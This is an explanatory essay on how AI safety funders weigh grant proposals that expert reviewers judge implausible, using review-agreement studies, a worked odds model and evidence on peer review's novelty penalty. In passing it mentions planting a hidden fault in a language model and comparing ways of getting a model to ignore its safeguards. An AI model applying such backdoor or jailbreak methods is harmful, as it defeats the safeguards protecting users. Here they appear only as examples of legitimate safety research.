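# How funders of AI safety research should treat proposals that expert reviewers find implausible

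## The decision a funder faces and how AI safety proposals are reviewed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the loss of human control. Alignment research is the branch concerned with what AI systems aim at. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, defines alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Some of the work is experimental. For example, a team might plant a hidden fault in a language model, then check whether standard safety training removes it. Other work is closer to pure mathematics, such as proving that a training procedure would produce safe behaviour if certain assumptions held.

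Much AI safety research happens outside the AI companies and depends on grants. Funders ask experts to review the proposals, and the experts judge some of them unlikely to work. The funder must then decide whether to support any of those proposals anyway. Always rejecting them would be simple, but then no idea could get money until experts already believed in it. That would be odd in a field whose own funders think today's methods will probably not be enough.

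From here on, "implausible" describes a proposal whose central idea reviewers think is unlikely to work. It does not cover proposals that are badly written, unimportant or harmful, although reviewers can easily mix these complaints in their comments.

### Who pays and who judges

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* by MATS, a fellowship programme that trains safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's own staff do most of the judging. MATS says they investigate grants, process incoming proposals and interview outside experts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives several recommenders separate influence over where its money goes. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly smaller grants, many to individuals, and its fund managers assess the applications. UK AISI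 runs the Alignment Project, whose backers include other governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Some of these funders support the same organizations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, named both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If one funder turns an applicant down, the applicant can try another, though there are few.

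Funders begin judging which research is promising before anyone reads an application. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million, listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked three areas as facing a high bar and encouraged applicants to choose others if they could. One of the three high-bar areas was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning new research agendas for controlling systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy still wanted such agendas because it saw an important possibility that none of the approaches under discussion would be sufficient. But a researcher with an unusual idea learned from the call that a different topic would stand a better chance.

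### One round from start to finish

The Alignment Project opened its first round on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and closed applications on 10 September. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Reviewers had little information at this stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants 500 words to explain the problem, their solution and what was new about it, another 500 for deliverables and a timeline, 200 for the budget, and space to list five earlier pieces of work. The institute's Research Sponsors, the experts who would later coach the shortlisted teams, read these expressions of interest. The published timetable gave them one week, which for 800 applications is more than 100 a day.

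They applied five criteria, which UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out at some length:

- **Relevance.** The research fits the project's objectives and addresses a well-defined problem.
- **Feasibility.** The approach is realistic within the time and budget, and "technically and logistically feasible".
- **Innovation.** The proposal is original and goes beyond incremental improvement.
- **Actionability.** The research will have tangible outputs, with some path to their being used.
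- **Capacity.** The team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and the budget is reasonable.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, an application had to pass all five criteria. Many funders instead rank proposals by an overall score and fund nothing below a certain score or rank, called the funding line. Under an overall score, a high mark for originality can make up for a low one for feasibility. When an application must pass every criterion, a reviewer who thinks the central idea will fail can stop it at feasibility, however original it is. UK AISI also told applicants that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically", so it may have applied the criteria less strictly in practice than on paper.

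A doubt could also end an application less directly, because the sponsors shortlisted proposals by their "likelihood of funding success" at the next stage. A sponsor who liked a strange idea but expected the later panel to dislike it therefore had a reason to leave it off the list. Making innovation one of the gates also does not guarantee that reviewers will reward it. They may impose a novelty penalty, which is a drop in a proposal's score for departing from existing work, other things equal.

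The sponsors shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to work with a sponsor on its plan, its budget and its explanation of how the research would be useful. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, which then went to a moderation board. The institute kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that didn't interest one funder might still interest another.

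Sixty projects received funding. New partners had by then brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Applicants came from 42 countries. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

At least 740 applications failed, and only 41 of them had reached the full review. The other 700 or so were rejected at the first stage, some presumably on eligibility and the rest on the basis of about 1,200 words and a list of past work. This put ideas that need more explanation to be believable at a disadvantage.

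Other funders choose proposals differently. Under a champion rule, one enthusiastic reviewer can secure funding for a proposal that the others doubt, which is close to the advocacy that the Alignment Project tried to keep out. In a partial lottery, the funder draws at random among proposals that reviewers have already judged good enough to fund. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also backs the Alignment Project. In ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, no technical reviewer can advance or reject an applicant. The reviewers give scores and recommendations, which a Programme Director weighs when making the final selection recommendations.

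There are no second-round results to compare with the first. The institute had expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute had invited unsuccessful applicants to revise and resubmit, but there was no new round for them to enter. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

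Part of the team that ran the round has left to found Resolution, a nonprofit that will pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment at once. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, of which $108 million is the base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive as calling it the funder's biggest technical safety grant so far. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

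The founders say they know of no approach of the kinds they favour that is "highly likely to succeed individually", and they describe their research as a set of bets "all of which could fail". A reviewer who judged each bet separately could reasonably mark several as doubtful. Some might count as long shots, which are grants with a low chance of success but a large payoff if they succeed. The founders' argument is about the bets taken together, and a funder can likewise judge its portfolio, all the grants it holds at once, by their combined result.

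### Four verdicts that sound alike

A reviewer can mean many different things by a bad mark, as one of the sixty funded projects illustrates. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Their optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which they hope will make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns. The project passed review, so the objections that follow are invented.

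Reviewers might object to the proposed optimiser for four reasons, and only the first would make the proposal implausible. One reviewer might think the optimiser will break down on large models, which is a doubt about the idea. Another might accept the idea but doubt that a university group can find the engineers and computing power to test it at scale. This is a doubt about the team, and a funder can sometimes resolve it with a collaborator or a larger budget. A third might believe the optimiser will do everything its designers hope but not improve safety, because predictable training does not necessarily give anyone control over a model's goals. A fourth might think success would do harm, because an optimiser that trains models faster and better also helps everyone who is building more powerful systems.

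Some rough arithmetic shows why a funder should keep these apart. Let *p* be the chance that the idea is sound, *q* the chance that the team can carry it out if it is, *V* the value of success and *C* the value of what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Ignoring any benefit from a failed project, the grant is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

A doubt about the idea lowers *p*, a doubt about the team lowers *q*, and a doubt about importance lowers *V*. A high enough value for another term can outweigh any of these doubts. Suppose a £500,000 grant would do £500,000 worth of good if spent elsewhere, and the team has an 80% chance of carrying out the idea if it is sound. If the idea has a 5% chance of being sound, success must be worth more than £12.5 million to justify the grant. If the chance is 0.5%, success must be worth more than £125 million. A reviewer could describe either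 idea as "unlikely to work", so the funder still needs to ask for a probability.

Harm is different because it makes *V* negative. A better idea or a stronger team then makes the grant worse, however large the upside was originally estimated to be.

The Alignment Project's criteria only partly follow these distinctions. Capacity covers the team, while relevance and actionability cover importance. Feasibility covers both whether the approach is sound and whether the schedule is realistic, so a panel could fail one proposal because it doubted the idea and another because twelve months looked too short. There is no separate criterion for harm. The institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so a team rejected at the first stage could not learn which objection had led to the rejection.

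### What a funder sees afterwards

A hit is a funded project that produces a result of large value, by a standard stated in advance. A missed hit is a declined proposal that would have been a hit if funded. Every decision ends in one of four ways:

| | Would succeed if funded | Would not succeed if funded |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund** | Hit: the funder can see the result | Failed grant: the funder can see this too |
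| **Decline** | Missed hit: usually invisible | Sound refusal: usually invisible |

The funder learns how the funded proposals in the top row turn out because grantees report back. Alignment Project grantees, for example, report against milestones, typically talk to their sponsor every month, and file a final report that the institute's staff review. The funder gets no such reports on proposals it rejected. It learns of a missed hit only if the applicants find money elsewhere, succeed, and somebody then checks who had turned them down.

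As a result, there is a lot a funder can't know about its own reviewers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a round the size of the Alignment Project's, 10% of the 60 funded projects become hits and 2% of the 740 declined ones would have done so. The hit rate, meaning the share of proposals that become hits, would then be five times higher among the proposals the reviewers chose than among those they declined. These would be good reviewers, but they would still have passed over about 15 hits while choosing six.

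This would not prove the funder wrong, since funding all 15 would have meant funding all 740. But the funder cannot know that the second figure is 2%, because its records would look the same if it were 0.2% or 8%. At 0.2%, the declined pile holds one or two missed hits, and the funder can safely keep its review process as it is. At 8%, the pile holds about 59, and the funder should change how it chooses proposals.

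The gap also affects grant officers' incentives. An officer may have to answer for a failed grant, which is on record, but nobody will ask about a rejected proposal that would have succeeded. Turning down a doubtful proposal is therefore safer for the officer, even when funding it would be better for the field.

### Why alignment is hard to review

Every research funder has that blind spot. Alignment has further problems, the first being that some of the systems in question do not exist yet. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that most of the techniques that might make early advanced AI safe rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, and that many of them seem likely to fail once it can. It wanted methods that would still work for AI far beyond human level, and was "far from confident" that any existing technique would.

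A reviewer can ask whether such a method works on a current model, but nobody can yet test it on the more capable future systems it is meant for. A method that fails on a current model may still work later, because some proposals depend on capable systems. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors, and weak systems may argue badly. Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, while the Alignment Project expected most of its grants to last between six months and two years.

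Researchers also disagree about basic premises. The founders of Resolution consider most of the AI companies' approaches "essentially reactive" because the methods work but come with no principled account of when they will fail. They want grounds for confidence, partly from mathematical guarantees, before anyone trains a superintelligent system. An experimentalist could reply that, as Resolution concedes, no such guarantees exist for the neural networks everyone is building. A reviewer from either side could find the other side's typical proposal implausible after reading little more than the summary. The funder would then learn more about the reviewer's school of thought than about the proposal. The problem is worse in a broad call such as the Alignment Project's, whose sixty grants range from learning theory to economics and cognitive science, because few reviewers have the expertise to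 judge all of those fields.

A funder can evaluate any group of reviewers by their agreement and their predictive validity. Agreement is how often two reviewers give the same proposal the same verdict, and a funder can measure it within a week by having two people review the same proposals. Predictive validity is how well reviewers' scores forecast what the research later achieves, and measuring it requires some accepted record of achievement. Most of the large studies of peer review come from biomedicine, where researchers can at least count papers, citations and patents. Alignment papers are cited too, but a much-cited method may still fail on the systems it was designed for.

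Specialists often lack an agreed test even for narrower questions. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard tasks for comparing methods, in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It had seen few cases in which interpretability methods beat simpler ones that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A theorem does not settle the question either. Resolution expects its own proofs to describe simplified settings, so experiments could still raise or lower confidence after a formally correct proof.

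The Alignment Project's final reports will have the same limit. The institute's staff will read each one to check whether the team achieved its agreed outcomes, but a team can achieve them with a method that later fails on a more capable model.

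## Estimate how much a reviewer's verdict is worth

When three experts all write that a proposal is unlikely to work, they could still all be wrong, and asking a fourth expert will not settle whether they are.

How often reviewers agree is only a loose guide to how accurate they are. Suppose two reviewers each pick the better of two proposals, and they make the same choice 80% of the time. On the 20% of pairs where they differ, exactly one of them is right. On the rest they are both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%. If they agreed only half the time, the range would be 25% to 75%. Frequent disagreement therefore limits how accurate reviewers can be on average, but they could agree often and still be mostly wrong. Experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers may well share their mistakes.

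A funder needs to know whether reviewers agree with each other and whether their verdicts predict results. There is now a direct measurement of how much reviewers agree about AI safety proposals. The closest evidence on prediction comes from research on language models, where experiments are quick enough to check who was right.

### How often AI safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety proposals. To provide a human baseline, it also measures how much experienced researchers agree with one another.

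Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which gives fellows four months for a project in experimental AI safety. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from each proposal a question that might have prompted it. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody had thought to test a safeguard against. The model then wrote 80 new proposals per question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the model itself, reduced these to three. This left 135 proposals of a few hundred words each, covering 45 questions. The team favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, and judged that this raised the quality but made the ideas less novel.

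Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. An overall score of 1 meant typical output from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher. The researchers also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two people in the other pair, so agreement that partners had reached by discussion did not count.

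The figures below show how often researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All verdicts | 53% | 49% |

On a first reading, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement for the group as a whole, but agreement did rise, to 68%, for verdicts in which the researcher ended up strongly confident. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores instead, agreement was 57%, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. But the 68% comes from only about 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

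For the finished benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with that researcher an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate rises to 83% on the 50 pairs where they could find another researcher who had scored both proposals, and falls to 70% without the four proposals that appear most often. A single researcher supplied the reference verdict for 38 of the 92 pairs.

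The 53% figure is the best guide to an ordinary first reading. Agreement in a real funding round may be somewhat higher, because applications vary more in quality than the 135 proposals, which had already passed several filters. The 77% figure covers cases in which a confident reader saw a wide gap, and funders seldom find those hard to decide.

None of this measures success, because nobody carried out the proposals. Baig and colleagues describe the 77% as the accuracy of experienced researchers, but they measured accuracy against another researcher's opinion. If the whole group were wrong about which kinds of safety research work, the figure would be the same.

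The scores were not forecasts either. The instructions asked for a judgement of overall quality and told researchers to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered, so a low score could mean "unoriginal" as easily as "implausible". The recorded discussions show how mixed the objections were. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations.
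- In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

The remaining disagreements had smaller causes, such as one researcher not knowing about earlier work. Fewer than a quarter of the disputes were therefore clearly about whether the idea would work.

Finally, a model wrote every proposal. The writing was good enough to pass as a person's. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier system in a real selection meeting for the Fellows Program, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. But proposals that a model wrote and a filter then pulled towards existing work probably include few strange ideas that somebody has been developing for years, so TASTE gives a funder little evidence about how reviewers treat such ideas.

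### How often the experts were right

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) checked experts' predictions against known results. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had already compared, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safeguards. They described each method to experts without giving the results, then asked which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

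The experts were 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They judged 45 pairs across five topics, including alignment, with five experts per topic. About two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin flip would be. Yet individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the consistency of reviewers' decisions at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference.

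The 75.1% overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. A figure of 75.1% means that two experts picked at random would agree somewhere between 55% and 63% of the time. That is still more agreement than chance would predict, although the experts were right no more often than chance. The 75.1% also isn't directly comparable with the 77% in TASTE, which compares one researcher's preference with other people's scores.

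Five reviewers will agree without being accurate if they are all impressed by the same feature and it has nothing to do with success. That feature may be sophistication. When Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, the experts had often picked the complex one.

Looking for the one expert with good judgement may not help a funder much. Wen and colleagues picked out the most accurate expert on each topic, and those experts were right only 60% of the time, even though they were picked and scored on the same pairs, which favours them.

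This result doesn't show that expert judgement is worthless. With 45 pairs, the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so they may have had modest skill. The pairs were also hard to judge, because both methods had appeared in papers, which presumably excluded the hopeless ones, and a method could win by a small margin. Funders also receive proposals with much more obvious faults, so the result is better evidence about ranking competent, similar ideas than about rejecting bad ones. It is also weak evidence about value, since a method can win on benchmarks without mattering to anyone.

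Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. Each researcher received a random idea from topics they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but had to keep the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results in short papers. Four or five reviewers then scored each paper without knowing where the idea came from.

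Both sets of reviewers used scales from 1 to 10. The last column below gives the correlation between ideas' scores before and after the work. A correlation of 1 would mean the first scores predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean they did not help predict them.

| | Average score before | Average score after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
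| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

Si and colleagues were mainly interested in the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas before anyone did the work, but that preference disappeared afterwards. For a funder, the correlations matter more, and all of them are close to zero. Reviewers' excitement was no better a guide, since the AI ideas that initially excited them most tended to do slightly worse later, with a correlation of −0.32.

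The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many of them assumed that the method would work and scored how interesting it would be if it did. One warned that the verdict was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". In the earlier formula, these reviewers were estimating *V*, the value of success, and leaving out *p*, the chance that the idea is sound. The funder would have read the score as a judgement of both. Reviewers also noticed problems in the finished papers that they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

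These correlations are uncertain too. With 19 human ideas, a measured value of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 0.6. The final scores are also opinions, though better informed ones. Different people gave the two sets of scores, so differences in taste would weaken the correlation even if the first reviewers had real insight. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, chosen so that one person could test them within three months. The average finished project scored below 4 overall, which on this scale meant rejection by a major AI conference, so there were probably few large successes to foresee.

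These findings apply fairly directly to safety projects that, like the experiments in both studies, use existing language models and give an answer within weeks or months. Reviewers have less evidence for judging proposals about systems that do not exist yet, so there is no obvious reason to expect better forecasts there. Much larger studies have compared grant scores at the US National Institutes of Health with later output, but they concern biomedicine and fit better with the evidence on low-ranked proposals.

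### What a verdict does to the odds

A funder can use all this to estimate roughly how much a reviewer's verdict is worth. To take an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 50 of them (5%) would succeed if funded. Reviewers call 40% of those 50 implausible, and 70% of the other 950.

The reviewers will then reject 20 of the 50 successes and 665 of the 950 failures as implausible. Of those 685 proposals, 20 (2.9%) would have succeeded, compared with 30 (9.5%) of the other 315. The reviews are useful, because a proposal the reviewers did not doubt is more than three times as likely to succeed. But two-fifths of all the successes are still among the proposals they rejected.

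The same calculation is quicker with odds. Let *s* be the share of successes that reviewers call implausible and *f* the share of failures that they call implausible. Then, for a proposal that they call implausible,

odds of success after the verdict = odds before the verdict × (*s* / *f*).

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Here *s* / *f* is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, so the verdict cuts those odds by a little less than half. If reviewers call successes and failures implausible equally often, *s* / *f* is 1 and the verdict doesn't change the odds, however many reviewers agree with it.

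The next table shows how the answer changes as reviewers improve, starting from the same 5%. The last column expresses their skill as a score on the kind of test that Wen and colleagues used, which is how often such a reviewer would pick correctly between one future success and one future failure, guessing when both got the same verdict.

| Successes they call implausible (*s*) | Failures they call implausible (*f*) | Chance if they call it implausible | Chance if they do not | Correct choices between a success and a failure |
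|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 55% |
| 40% | 70% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 65% |
| 20% | 70% | 1.5% | 12.3% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.6% | 32.1% | 90% |

The reviewers in the example would choose correctly 65% of the time, which is better than the expert panels did and better than the 60% from the experts whom Wen and colleagues selected with hindsight. Real proposals may be easier to tell apart than the pairs Wen and colleagues used, so 65% may be achievable. But the 2.9% figure already depends on fairly good reviewers. A funder who has only a reviewer's general doubt could reasonably assume that the verdict lowers a 5% chance to between 3% and 5%. A reviewer who can point to a specific error, such as a step in a proof that fails, deserves much more weight.

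The effect on the decision depends on how much a success would be worth. For a £500,000 grant like the one in the earlier arithmetic, a success must be worth at least £10 million if the overall chance is 5%, and about £17 million if it is 2.9%. Some proposals will fall short of the higher minimum, but a funder that believed a success would be worth £100 million should not change its mind because of one such verdict. Reviewers would have to be excellent for their verdict to lower the chance to 0.6%, which would raise the minimum to about £86 million.

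The starting success rate usually matters more than the reviewers' verdict. A negative verdict from the reviewers in the example lowers a proposal's chance of success from 1% to 0.6%, or from 20% to 12.5%. A funder should therefore estimate how often comparable projects have succeeded before it asks what reviewers think of this one. Its own records will help with that estimate, but much less with *s*, because they seldom include the successes the funder missed.

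How often reviewers agree matters when a funder uses more than one. If two reviewers from the example make their mistakes independently and both call a proposal implausible, its chance falls from 5% to 1.7%. If the second reviewer always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance is 2.9%, the same as after one review. Independent reviewers with these error rates would agree on about 58% of proposals. A funder whose reviewers agree on 90% should not treat their verdicts as separate pieces of evidence, at least until it knows whether they share knowledge or prejudice.

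### AI models as extra reviewers

So far, AI models have not been accurate enough on TASTE to provide a valuable second opinion, although a model can read 800 applications in an afternoon and its mistakes might differ from people's. Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to predict which proposal in each of the 92 pairs the researcher had preferred. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. With so few pairs, only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, and only barely. Two models released after Fable 5, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% and 48%.

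Some of the models' errors look fixable. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Some models also changed their estimates considerably when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, so a funder that uses a model should run each comparison in both orders.

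Another difference, over novelty, matters more for unusual proposals. Baig and colleagues had five of the models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel. The human researchers tended to prefer the proposal the models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own preferences had almost no consistent relation to novelty and instead followed their judgments of importance, which matched the researchers' preferences only weakly. A model that screened applications might therefore pass over original work that these researchers would have liked.

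TASTE tests whether models share researchers' preferences. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined something closer to a feasibility check, namely whether a model can tell if the planned experiments would properly test the idea. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled proposals sound or unsound using the soundness scores the conference's reviewers had given the papers.

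Ho and colleagues tested 12 models. Under ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, rejected every proposal under the stricter instructions.

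When a model rejects a proposal under ordinary instructions, the odds that the proposal is sound fall to about a third of what they were, but they fall only to about four-fifths if the model was told to be harsh. Harsh instructions also produce many more rejections. A funder that wants a model to flag problems would do better to keep the ordinary instructions and look closely at the few proposals the model rejects.

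The conference reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their marks may partly reflect results that the models were not given. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Newer versions of the models now exist, and soundness is only part of plausibility, since a well-designed experiment can test a false idea. But when Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly did not match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model can therefore catch gross design errors, including some that a tired reviewer might miss.

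Training can make models much better at forecasting results. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while the same model without the extra training was right about half the time. On the 45 pairs that the experts also judged, it got 29 right and they got 22, a difference that could be luck. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, so it was probably not just remembering papers.

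A funder could build something similar for some alignment proposals. Past results are available for training a model to predict which of two methods will score better on an existing safety benchmark. There are no such results for methods meant to control systems that nobody has built. A model trained on published comparisons would also learn what has worked recently, which may be a poor guide to an idea that departs from it.

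Models are already stronger at a related task. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research problems, including one type that involved making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same result. On average, it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

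That is a different skill from reviewing, because the model could try something, see what happened and try again, and it never had to decide in advance whether a project deserved money. Jaffe and Sherburn had also chosen the problems partly because they give quick feedback. A funder could still use this skill, but only when an existing model can settle the reviewers' doubt. For example, if reviewers doubt that an effect will appear in a second language model, an AI system may be able to design a small experiment to find out before the panel meets, which would give the funder a result to consider alongside the reviewers' opinions.

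## Correct for the penalty that reviewers put on novel work

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers misjudge every kind of proposal equally often. If they score proposals lower for departing from existing work, funders should adjust for that penalty. An experiment at a medical school gives a rough estimate of its size. Correcting for a penalty that small matters for proposals near the funding line but does almost nothing for a proposal that reviewers ranked at the bottom.

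### How researchers measure novelty

A common way to measure novelty is to count new combinations of familiar things. In biomedicine, trained librarians label each article with keywords from a fixed list of more than 26,000, covering topics, methods and approaches. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) hired a librarian to label grant proposals in the same way. A proposal with 12 keywords contains 66 pairs of keywords. They measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in some 21 million published articles.

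This measure misses concepts too new to have a keyword and new arguments about familiar topics. It also scores a pointless combination as highly as an inspired one.

Other researchers measure novelty by the journals that a paper cites. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) scored papers for citing pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight for pairs from distant fields. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1% for its field and year. This measure picks out work that crosses fields, but it can miss a paper that presents a radical idea and cites only the usual journals.

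Neither method measures how plausible or risky an idea is. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Doctors generally blamed stress and acid, so many of their peers were sceptical, but the idea was fairly easy to test.

### The medical school experiment

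Boudreau and colleagues worked with a US medical school to redesign the first stage of a grant competition on an endocrine disease. The school invited short proposals from single authors and received 150, which averaged about six pages. It recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators. They averaged 101 publications each, but only about a third had published on the disease.

Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research", which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. The organisers assigned proposals at random, so differences between the scores of near and distant evaluators could not come from specialists receiving weaker proposals.

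The results appear in a 2012 working paper by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, and in a 2016 journal article. Both report a penalty for novelty, but they differ in ways that matter for estimating its size. In the table, a standard deviation measures how widely proposals vary around the average.

| | 2012 working paper | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
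| Reviews behind the main estimate | 2,130 | 689 |
| Adjustments | The evaluator and the number of keywords | Also the topic, the author's record and features of the proposal |
| Penalty per standard deviation of novelty | 0.24 points | About 0.77 points |
| Shape | Close to a straight line | Scores rise with a little novelty, then fall, mainly for the most novel fifth |
| Role of feasibility | Explains 23% of the penalty | Not reported |

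The 2016 article uses fewer reviews because only applicants from the host university had the background data needed for the extra adjustments. It reports that scores fell by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposals, which works out to about 0.77 points per standard deviation.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on those adjustments. Without them, scores fell by only 0.25 points from the least to the most novel proposals, which is compatible with no penalty. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments reveal a real effect, since adding more of them generally made the estimate larger. Novel proposals may have had other features that evaluators liked, such as covering more topics, which would have hidden the penalty in the raw scores. That interpretation is reasonable, but random assignment does not support it, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal.

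The easiest figure to use also comes from the working paper. Boudreau and colleagues lowered each proposal's average score by 0.24 points while leaving the others unchanged, then recalculated its rank. Proposals fell by an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. The 2016 article does not repeat this calculation. The 0.24 comes from the full set of reviews and lies between the article's adjusted and unadjusted estimates, so it is a sensible starting point.

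The experiment's better-supported result is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications and ranked the pairs from closest to most distant. The closest evaluators scored proposals an estimated 1.10 points lower than the most distant ones did, or 0.86 points lower after allowing for some evaluators being harsher in general. This result does rest on random assignment, and it held across the range of evaluators.

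### Why the evaluators marked novel work down

Doubts about whether novel projects were feasible seem to explain only a minority of the penalty that evaluators gave them. Evaluators had scored feasibility separately, and when Boudreau and colleagues took those scores into account in 2012, the novelty penalty shrank by 23%.

The penalty does not seem to come from evaluators protecting their own work. If it did, those closest to a novel proposal should have reacted to its novelty differently from those with nothing at stake, and Boudreau and colleagues found no such difference. The effect of an evaluator's distance from a proposal also did not vary clearly with the evaluator's seniority or gender.

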